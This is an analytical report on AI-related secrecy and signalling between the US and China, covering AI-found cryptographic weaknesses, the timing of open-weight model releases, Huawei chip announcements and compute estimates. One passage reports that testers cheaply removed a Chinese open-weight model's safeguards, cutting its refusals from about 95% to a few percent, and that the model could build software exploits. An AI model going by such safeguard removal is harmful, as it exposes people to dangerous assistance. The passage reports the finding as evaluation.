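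It is easy to claim a discovery without naming the algorithm, so the claim needs outside support. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) provides some. It reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, so this was a second opinion on the same information, and he didn't say whether British experts had reproduced the result.

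The companies' own behaviour is better evidence. They had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but have moved this forward to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive if they were only bluffing. Britain, however, has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its most important systems. Whitehouse expected that only states, not criminals, would be able to exploit the discovery.

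The announcement fits Mahnken's definition of selective disclosure, but its main audience was friendly. The government wanted American organisations to replace their cryptography, and told them just enough to make them hurry. Green and Long's two variables also favour revealing. Two companies had found the weaknesses separately, so neither could assume that nobody else knew of them, and replacing cryptography takes years.

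The disadvantage is that China now knows a search for such weaknesses is likely to succeed, and roughly where to look. It can also replace its own cryptography sooner. This matters to the NSA, which protects American systems but also reads foreign communications, and so has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. No public evidence shows how it weighed these two aims.

Anthropic has published other results in cryptography. In July it described attacks, found with Mythos Preview, on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The four papers of November 30 came from an internal research version of Claude. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of them set out a quantum attack on the new post-quantum standards that would need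 more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Anthropic seems to publish when no working system is at risk and to hold back when one is. A safety motive would explain this pattern, but so could government pressure.

The administration asked the companies to pause this line of research. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but a Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request. According to these accounts, Anthropic had held off since October and Google stopped in November.

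In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not mention a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

According to the Reuters story, the NSA is considering going further, with security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and a first look for itself at any significant finding. The agency could then decide whether to have a weakness fixed or keep it for its own use. This time the companies partly made that choice by finding the flaws and pressing for speed.

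One motive for the pause was fear that China would steal the work. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. If so, the companies may be better at keeping their methods from the public than from the Chinese government.

### What Chinese developers keep back

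Chinese companies also keep some of their best models closed. In 2025 Alibaba published the parameters of many of its Qwen models but only sold access to the largest, Qwen3-Max. Alibaba could have done this just to make customers pay for its strongest model, so the decision is poor evidence of an instruction from the state.

There is better evidence that Beijing restricts travel by AI experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would give away confidential information and that American authorities might detain them. Travel limits can slow the spread of methods, but they don't show that any company is withholding a finished model.

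None of this is as strong as the evidence for the June order in Washington, perhaps partly because an order in China would be less likely to become public. Anthropic published its objections to the American government's order on the day it arrived, and a Chinese company would take a much larger risk by doing the same.

### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

Anthropic's releases allow a rough estimate of the delay between a developer having new abilities and the public getting them. The company announced Mythos Preview in April and was selling Fable 5 to the public by June 12. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, as the later pair reportedly are, the public got roughly the Preview's general abilities about two months after the announcement. The true delay was longer, because a developer has a working model for some time before announcing it. The public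 still doesn't have access to the most dangerous abilities.

The cryptography findings show that a gap exists but not how long it is. Unreleased models were doing this work by the summer or soon after. The exact dates, which the companies are keeping secret, would help a rival work out when American laboratories first had models this capable.

A given delay also matters more when progress is fast. If models began to improve four times as fast, a model three months ahead of the public one would be ahead by a year of progress at the old pace. A rival who assumed that a short delay meant a small gap would badly underestimate the lead.

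### What developers must make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and manage severe risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar requirement from January 1, 2027. Outsiders can therefore read how a company says it decides whether a model is safe to release, but the federal government keeps its own review framework secret.

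Neither law requires a company to announce a model it is keeping in-house. California's law comes closest, because developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The public does not receive these summaries.

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion. The authorities publish lists of approved services. The measures do not require companies to publish a safety framework. They also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that keeps a model to itself does not have to register anything under them.

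## Are open-weight releases timed for political effect?

Several Chinese developers released the weights of their strongest models while American companies were restricting access to theirs. There is good evidence that Beijing now wants Chinese models to spread abroad, but very little that anyone chose a release date to make a political point. Commentators nonetheless often treat the dates as messages to Washington, especially those of DeepSeek's R1 and V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

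### Three Chinese releases

DeepSeek (2026), in its list of releases, dates R1 to January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The US Constitution fixes that date, so the company could have timed the release to match it. But R1 was also the latest in a quick series of launches. DeepSeek had shown an early version in November, published the V3 model on December 26 and launched a phone app on January 15. Chinese New Year fell on January 29, which gave any Chinese company a reason to finish work before the holiday.

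China's leaders did not act as if they had planned a show of strength. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says they seemed surprised by R1's success and then invited leading AI developers to high-level party meetings. R1 became famous when Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value in one day, a week after the inauguration. So the state approved of R1's success, but the release date itself is the only evidence that anyone chose it for political reasons.

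DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, close to several events that could explain the timing. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only hours earlier, according to *China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release* (Liu, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Beijing the next month (Dawn, 2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* (2026) called the timing "deliberate" because it came about a year after R1. The gap was actually 15 months, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek was aiming for the anniversary.

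V4 was also late. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates Chinese reporting that attributes the delay to a serious training failure in mid-2025, changes in how DeepSeek made decisions, and the work of moving its training software from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend. If so, DeepSeek could still pick the launch day but had much less choice about the month.

There is some evidence of state involvement in V4, but it concerns hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek optimised the model to run on Ascend chips, "reportedly at Beijing's direction". If so, the government's main effect on the release date may have been to delay it. V4 therefore rates as coincidence, the weakest grade of evidence for political timing.

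Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and said that it performed almost as well as Anthropic's Fable. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) presented the US government's withdrawal of Fable a month earlier as background to the launch. But Fable 5 had reportedly been back in use since July 1, so a launch meant to exploit its absence would have come in June.

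A better match is the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai on the day of the launch. Xi gave the keynote and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new Chinese-led group of nearly 30 countries founded the day before, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The conference is also a trade fair. Its organisers counted more than 260 large models debuting there, according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3*).

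Moonshot probably chose K3's release date to coincide with the conference, but a company looking for customers would have done the same. The Global Times then presented K3 as a sign of China's rising AI capabilities, and Xi reaffirmed the country's commitment to open-source AI. These responses count as state approval or use, the middle grade, and K3 is the only one of the three launches where such approval or use has any bearing on the date.

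### How often would dates match by chance?

Suppose that 12 political events a year matter, and that a release counts as a match if it falls within a seven-day window around one of them. If the windows don't overlap, they cover 84 days, or about 23% of the year. A release on a random date has a 77% chance of missing them all, and the chance that eight such releases all miss is 0.77⁸, or about 12%. A laboratory that ignores politics therefore still has about an 88% chance of at least one match. Eight is a realistic number of releases, since DeepSeek's list has eight entries for 2025, although one is the phone app.

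A match should therefore barely change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory times its releases politically, and that a laboratory doing so would be certain to produce a match. One match among eight releases should raise that estimate to about 22%. If the observer had instead named a single release in advance and it fell in one of the windows, the estimate should rise to about 52%.

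R1 is a harder case because it came out on the day of the inauguration. If only exact days count, a laboratory with eight releases has about a 23% chance of releasing a model on the day of one of the 12 events. With five such laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is about 74%. An inauguration is a bigger event than most, which supports the political reading a little, but nobody drew up the list of events before looking at the releases.

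Some models also have more than one release date, which gives more chances to match a release to a political event. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, ten days after the launch (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). DeepSeek followed the V4 preview with a general release on August 13.

The calculation treats release dates as random, but companies avoid holidays, launch at conferences and respond to each other's releases. The 88% is therefore only a rough figure, but these habits also give releases more ways to coincide with a political event without any political intent.

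### American timing by the same standard

An observer in Beijing could make an equally good case against the United States. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 hours before DeepSeek released V4, which the industry had long awaited. On April 23, the day before V4's release, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo accusing mainly Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale, and the State Department sent a diplomatic cable the next day, according to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves*. Officials may have wanted to spoil DeepSeek's launch, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

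Two House committees published a report on Chinese models on November 20, 2026, hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* contrasted the president's warm tone with the lawmakers' warnings. The committee chairmen may have wanted to undercut the meeting, or they may simply have finished their inquiry, which had begun in April.

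The American government's interest in open models is easier to document. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The committee chairmen also asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines already offer such models. If one of them used government compute for its next release, that would count as state approval, the same grade a Chinese developer gets for taking money from a state fund, but it wouldn't show that officials had chosen the release date.

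### What better evidence would look like

The best evidence of political timing would be an order that names a release date, or an insider's account of officials asking a company to wait or hurry. Evidence that a developer held back a finished model until a political event, at some commercial cost, would also help. Without inside information, observers could record in advance which events they expect a laboratory to time its releases for, then count how many of their predictions were right and how many were wrong.

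China's export rules may soon create records that help show whether open-weight releases are timed for political effect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. The controls would cover models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. If the ministry adopts them, some open-weight releases will need a licence with an application date and an approval date. If someone outside the ministry saw those records, a licence that was held for two months and approved on the eve of a summit would be much stronger evidence of political timing than anything available for R1, V4 or K3.

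### The House committees' finding

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, makes a broader claim about why Chinese developers publish weights at all. It finds that open-weight distribution is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", that state policy and capital support it, and that Chinese companies have begun to make money from it.

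The committees' best evidence is a published instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, that calls for open-source projects with "international influence" (*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*). But the State Council issued it in August 2025, seven months after R1. It shows what the government wanted once open models had succeeded, but does not explain why DeepSeek published its weights. The policy also has other aims. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* finds that the policy's public vision for AI is mostly about governing China's own society and economy.

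The committees also quote researchers at a state academy, who describe a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is close to the committees' theory, but it doesn't show that officials ordered such a strategy. Leading Chinese developers run at a heavy loss, with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. This support counts as state approval, though many American AI companies lose money too.

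The last two pieces of evidence are new licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the best models. The committees see a trap, in which users adopt a cheap product and pay for it later. The talks about restrictions could also mean that Beijing hadn't settled on a strategy. In July 2026 speculation was growing that safety worries would lead Chinese regulators to stop open releases, according to Trivium China (2026), and Xi's speech in Shanghai attracted attention because he said the releases would continue.

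The chairmen also held this view before they investigated. When they opened the inquiry in April, they wrote that Beijing had been "explicit" that spreading open-weight AI served its interests, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. They may have been right, but their finding is not an independent test of that view. Part of the report is classified, so the public can't weigh all of its evidence.

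A shortage of compute is a good commercial explanation for at least one of these releases. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have the capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A company in this position can publish the weights and let others run the model on their own hardware. It then earns nothing from most users, which would explain why it wants large users to negotiate.

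Market share is another motive. Fortune (2026) attributes Chinese companies' openness to tighter capital, limited compute and a less profitable home market, all of which push them towards customers abroad. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the three most used models in October 2026 were Chinese. Open releases may also help with recruitment, since many researchers like to work where outsiders can see and use what they build, but this motive is hard to demonstrate.

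Commercial motives are compatible with a state strategy, because a government that wants influence abroad and a company that wants foreign users will often do the same thing. A case where the two goals conflict would distinguish them. Alibaba's decision to keep its largest Qwen model closed, for example, looks more like an attempt to protect revenue than to maximise foreign dependence.

The dependence on Chinese models is also not very deep so far. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the committees that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take up to six months but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Overall, the evidence is consistent with Beijing noticing its companies' success with open models and then deciding to support it. The committees have not shown that Beijing designed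 the approach from the start.

### A signal that anyone can test

Whatever the motive, publishing weights is an unusual way to show strength, because it lets everyone, including the developer's rivals, run the model on any task for as long as they like. A government that parades a missile, by contrast, controls how closely outsiders can examine it. The developer can still choose flattering benchmarks for its announcement, but the model's abilities are hard to fake because outsiders will soon find out if it is worse than advertised.

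Outsiders may also find things in a model that its developer would rather they hadn't. In September 2026 an American laboratory reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. For an estimated $4,400, testers largely removed the model's safeguards, cutting the share of harmful requests it refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Inspection can also expose a developer's customers. An independent developer worked out that the flagship coding model of Anysphere, an American company, was built on one of Moonshot's. Released weights may also hold clues about the chips a model's developer used.

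Open weights show that a developer can build a model at least that capable, but not what it has kept in-house. In July, Chinese officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and the talks reportedly covered models that the companies had not yet released.

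## Are Chinese chip announcements timed as messages against US export controls?

Several Chinese chip announcements have coincided with American visits, trade talks or disputes over export controls, and Chinese state media have presented some of them as proof that the controls don't work. But no public evidence shows that officials chose any of the dates. China has also kept some of its most important chipmaking advances quiet, and outsiders learned of them only from teardowns and anonymous sources.

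### The Mate 60 Pro

On August 29, 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with little publicity. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, who oversaw chip export controls, was visiting China at the time. Huawei's homepage didn't mention the phone's processor or its 5G support, according to nextpit.

American controls had badly damaged Huawei's phone business. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2020 it barred foreign factories that used American technology from making Huawei's chips. Early in 2023 Huawei hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Washington had also tried to stop SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from producing chips more advanced than 10 nanometres (nm). Such figures label generations of chipmaking technology, and a smaller number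 means more transistors in the same area.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, bought the phone and examined its processor, the Kirin 9000s. Its analysts measured the spacing of the chip's smallest features and found it tighter than in SMIC's 14 nm process but looser than in a typical 5 nm one. They concluded that SMIC had made the chip with a second-generation 7 nm process called N+2. Leading chipmakers elsewhere were already producing 3 nm and 4 nm chips.

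Chinese state media celebrated the phone's launch. CSIS quotes editorials that called the sanctions ineffective and said that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) agreed with the China analyst Bill Bishop that the launch was an "orchestrated snub" to Raimondo. It argued that state media would not have praised the phone so loudly if Beijing had disapproved of the timing.

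This is evidence of approval but not of planning, since the government would probably have praised the phone even if the timing was luck. Huawei's links to the state make planning more plausible, because the government had reportedly put Huawei and SMIC at the centre of a new chip programme that March. But one might expect a company trying to embarrass a visiting minister to mention the chip. Huawei may have launched the phone quietly to send a message it could deny, or to avoid provoking new controls. It also had a commercial reason to launch in late August, since Apple releases new iPhones every September.

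The launch may have been aimed at Beijing rather than an American audience. ChinaTalk suggested that Huawei might have hurried it to persuade the Chinese government, which was preparing a $40 billion chip fund, to keep paying for advanced manufacturing. The evidence that the state used the phone as a deliberate message therefore gets the middle grade, but the only evidence that the date was chosen for that purpose is the coincidence in timing.

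### What the chip showed

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, typically at 193 nm, and can't print the densest patterns on 7 nm chips in one exposure.

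SMIC got around this with multiple patterning, as James explains in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. It splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, each slightly offset so that the lines of one fall between the lines of another. Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous ones, which raises costs and the risk of ruining the chip.

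The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was already mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, and SMIC was selling simple 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest. A phone processor is harder to make because it contains dense blocks of memory. The Mate 60 Pro therefore showed that SMIC had become better at using machines it already had, and that the ban on EUV machines had never made 7 nm impossible.

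It was weaker evidence about the broader controls of October 2022, because SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, under earlier rules with large gaps. Under those rules, officials would refuse licences by default only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below, but most equipment used to make those chips can also make older ones. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.

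The phone also did not show that China could manage without foreign technology. CSIS's industry sources said Chinese toolmakers could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm factory needs. They also thought Huawei had probably designed the chip with pirated American software. The phone's memory came from SK Hynix, a South Korean company that said it had stopped doing business with Huawei.

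The chip's importance depended on how many SMIC could make, and therefore on its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 600 chips the size of the Kirin 9000s, which measures 107 square millimetres. An 80% yield gives 480 working chips and a 30% yield gives 180, at nearly the same manufacturing cost. Large AI processors are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random and half of the phone chips have none, a processor six times larger has about a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶) of having none. Designers can make some flawed processors usable by switching off the damaged parts, but low yields still make large chips expensive.

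It helps to distinguish a working sample, a product on sale and production at scale. A laboratory can make a sample at any cost. A product on sale shows that a company can repeat the work, though perhaps at a loss. The Mate 60 Pro was soon more than a token release. CSIS reported that Huawei expected to sell roughly 40 million phones in 2023, about half of them with the new 7 nm chips. Making 20 million working chips would take about 67,000 wafers if half the chips on each wafer worked, and twice as many if a quarter did.

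These were forecasts, and sales don't show what the chips cost to make. Kirk Yang, a technology analyst quoted in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone* (Lim, 2023), thought Huawei was probably losing money on every one.

In October 2023 Raimondo told a Senate committee that reports of the phone's chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that her department needed "different tools" to enforce the controls. *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* (Manners, 2024) reports that in April 2024 she told CBS News the chip showed the controls were working because it was years behind American ones. The statements are compatible, since SMIC had passed the limit Washington set for it but remained well behind TSMC. But Raimondo was defending her own policy, so her reassurance deserves the same caution as the celebrations in Chinese state media.

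### Huawei starts to advertise

For two years Huawei said little about its chips, so people relied on rumours. This led some observers to overestimate the processor in the folding laptop Huawei launched in May 2025, which they thought might be a breakthrough 5 nm chip. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that SMIC had made it with the same 7 nm process as the Mate 60 Pro's chip.

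On September 18, 2025, Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced a plan for the company's Ascend AI chips. He promised the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028, with computing power doubling each time. He also said that Huawei now had its own high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Goh and Pan (2025), in *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans*, wrote that people would probably see the speech as carefully timed, because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to talk the next day.

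The date of the speech is poor evidence of this, because Xu was speaking at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference, which opened on the third Thursday of September in both 2025 and 2026. The decision to publish a roadmap in 2025 is more interesting because of what was happening in the Chinese market. Chinese regulators had accused Nvidia of breaking competition law three days before the speech, and had reportedly ordered large technology companies to stop buying its AI chips. Those companies needed to know what they could buy instead. Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the published text of the speech, gives customers' interest as the reason for showing the roadmap.

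The speech was also too candid to be simply a show of strength. Xu repeated an earlier warning that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time. He boasted that a planned Huawei system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next one, but it would use 56.8 times as many processors. By Huawei's own figures, each of its chips would therefore have about an eighth of the computing power of each of Nvidia's.

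A roadmap is easy to publish, but customers will notice if the chips don't arrive. At its 2026 conference, Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two versions and moved the version for training models forward by three quarters, to early 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the company also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. David Wang, by then the rotating chairman, said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems but did not say how many chips they contained, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Outsiders therefore learned about dates and customers but little about how many chips Huawei was making.

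Huawei made its boldest claim on May 25, 2026, when it predicted at an engineering conference in Shanghai that by 2031 it would design chips with as many transistors per unit of area as a 1.4 nm process allows. It plans to do this by stacking circuits and shortening signal paths rather than continuing to shrink transistors. Reuters' *Huawei proposes new path for chip development amid US sanctions* (2026) noted that the company gave no independent performance data. According to Caixin Global (2026), industry insiders cautioned that the density figures were not directly comparable with those of ordinary chips. Investors nevertheless welcomed the announcement, and Fortune (2026) reported that SMIC's shares rose by more than 18%.

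The first phone chip to use this design, the Kirin 9050 Pro, followed in September. Global Times' *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (2026) relayed claims that the chip had about 55% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. Huawei presented it openly, unlike the chip in the Mate 60 Pro. On October 1, China's National Day, the company launched the Mate 90 series, whose top model uses the same chip. National Day is a patriotic date, but it also begins a long holiday, when people have time to shop. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), published by the same state-run newspaper, cited analysts who presented the series as progress in overcoming American controls, which is another case of the state making use of a product.

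### Advances that China did not announce

The largest reported advance came out through anonymous sources. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a government-run laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. According to two people familiar with the project, the machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019, though Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that it works.

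Sources told Reuters that recruits who had once worked for ASML received identity cards in false names, and that Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. If the sources are right, the government was trying to hide the project, and the article came from a leak rather than an announcement.

The article appeared less than two weeks after Trump's H200 announcement. Someone who wanted tighter controls had a reason to talk to reporters, and so did someone in China who wanted to show that controls were pointless. We can't tell from the date which of them did, if either.

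Reuters reported another quiet advance on July 28, 2026, when Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company without a website, as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines. These machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and chipmakers can use them for multiple patterning. The company reportedly planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that building a few machines is very different from building ones that work reliably over thousands of wafers.

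The clearest official act came on October 9, 2025, three weeks after Xu's speech, when China barred TechInsights, a company that inspects Chinese chips, from doing business with Chinese organisations and individuals. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) said the company had uncovered some of Huawei's most closely guarded technology and its continuing reliance on foreign chips. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused a group of foreign companies, including TechInsights, of military cooperation with Taiwan and of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese enterprises.

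This is a documented instruction, although the ministry did not say which accusation applied to which company. It suggests that Beijing disliked having outsiders examine Huawei's chips, even though a teardown had made the Mate 60 Pro famous. The ban did not stop the teardowns. That December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a more advanced SMIC process in Huawei's next flagship phone. SemiAnalysis later found that the process packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 6 nm process but was less mature and more expensive.

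| Case | How it became public | Stage reached at the time | Evidence of a political purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro, August 2023 | Quiet sale and a teardown | Product on sale, with large volumes forecast | State media used it, but only coincidence supports planned timing |
| Ascend roadmap, September 2025 | Speech at an annual conference | Plans for future chips | Coincidence of timing |
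| EUV prototype, December 2025 | Anonymous sources | Machine under test, no working chips | Reported secrecy, no sign of official publicity |
| 1.4 nm-equivalent target, May 2026 | Speech at an engineering conference | Projection for 2031 | None beyond Huawei's own publicity |
| Immersion DUV machines, July 2026 | Anonymous sources | Early production of a few machines | No sign of official publicity |
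| Kirin 9050 Pro, September 2026 | Open launch | Product launch, volume unknown | State media used it |

### How Washington responded

People have used the same chips to argue both that export controls have failed and that they should be tighter. CSIS points out that the first conclusion doesn't follow, because controls can fall short of their goals and still slow a rival down. The first argument tends to be about banning Nvidia chips, because if Huawei can sell good AI chips, a ban achieves less and American companies lose sales. The second tends to be about restricting chipmaking machines, which becomes more attractive if Huawei needs foreign machines to make its chips.

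SMIC had tried not to draw attention to its first 7 nm chip, but ChinaTalk says that reporting on it in the summer of 2022 helped push through the Biden administration's tighter export controls that October. Officials were already well into work on the controls by August, so the reports may have added urgency rather than started the process.

The US tightened its chip controls in October 2023, less than two months after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. The phone probably didn't cause the new rules, though it may have made them easier to defend. After its release, the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher pressed for tighter rules, and TechInsights' vice chair predicted "even greater restrictions". But such rules take months to prepare, and one main target was Nvidia's weaker chips for China, which had nothing to do with SMIC.

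The Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China less than three months after Huawei published its roadmap, but the State Department told Reuters that it had strengthened enforcement against exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. The official argument that H200 sales would help American technology is more persuasive if Chinese buyers might otherwise turn to Huawei, so Huawei's progress could have helped to loosen the chip controls. Nvidia's lobbying could also have contributed. By November 2026, Washington was tightening controls again with the rule on remote access.

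If the Mate 60 Pro was meant to persuade Washington to drop its controls, it failed for at least two years. It did more for Huawei at home, where the company raised its sales forecast and Chinese technology shares rose. Huawei's interests also differ from those of a government that wants the controls gone, because restrictions on Nvidia protect Huawei's home market even though restrictions on chipmaking machines hurt the company.

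Huawei's executives have since argued that the controls backfired. *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Xu credited the American restrictions with letting China's chip industry grow. Xu would have reason to say this even if the controls were hurting the industry, because it might persuade Washington to drop them. The people who described the EUV project to Reuters said the restrictions had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

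### Why hide progress in chipmaking?

A government that publicises progress in chipmaking also shows its rivals the gaps in their export controls. SMIC benefited from loosely written licensing rules as long as officials in Washington didn't realise how much it could do with ordinary equipment. The EUV project relies on parts from older ASML machines, middlemen who conceal the final buyer, and restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Foreign governments can obstruct all of these once they know about them. By Green and Long's criteria, China should conceal such progress, because the adversary can respond fairly easily and China has no substitute.

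Maintenance is another weak point, because Chinese factories run on foreign machines that need spare parts and servicing. ChinaTalk warned in 2023 that a ban on servicing could leave the machines unusable. As long as China depends on this support, every impressive chip risks provoking a response that would stop SMIC from making more.

The same reasoning may explain why Huawei became more open. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, thought the 2025 roadmap reflected growing confidence that American controls no longer threatened China's progress. A company with less to fear from new restrictions can advertise with less risk, and it needs to advertise to win customers from Nvidia. It still gains little by revealing which machines and suppliers it depends on. If Aishengna's machines prove reliable, China will also risk less by discussing its factories.

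## How many AI chips does China have, and why do estimates disagree?

Public estimates for 2026 put the computing power available to Chinese AI developers at the equivalent of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. The range is wide because smugglers brought in some of the chips, foreign data centres rent out others without publishing customer lists, and Huawei doesn't say how many it makes. Analysts also count different things, so some of the best-known disputes are between figures that could all be correct.

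### Adding up the parts

Estimates of China's compute usually add up four sources: foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled chips, chips made in China, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These chips differ greatly in power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this method in the spring of 2026 and reached these figures:

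| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales by public companies |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Court cases, press reports and a simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and sales estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known data-centre projects, tenders and a simulation |
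| **Total** | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range for the total, but the low end is almost exactly the sum of the four estimates' low ends, and the high end is almost exactly the sum of their high ends. All four estimates would rarely be too low or too high together, so a true 90% range is probably narrower, unless their errors have a common cause.

Estimates depend heavily on the unit used. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model for users, because of its high memory bandwidth. Converting to H100-equivalents also assumes that chips perform as advertised, which is less certain for Huawei's than for Nvidia's.

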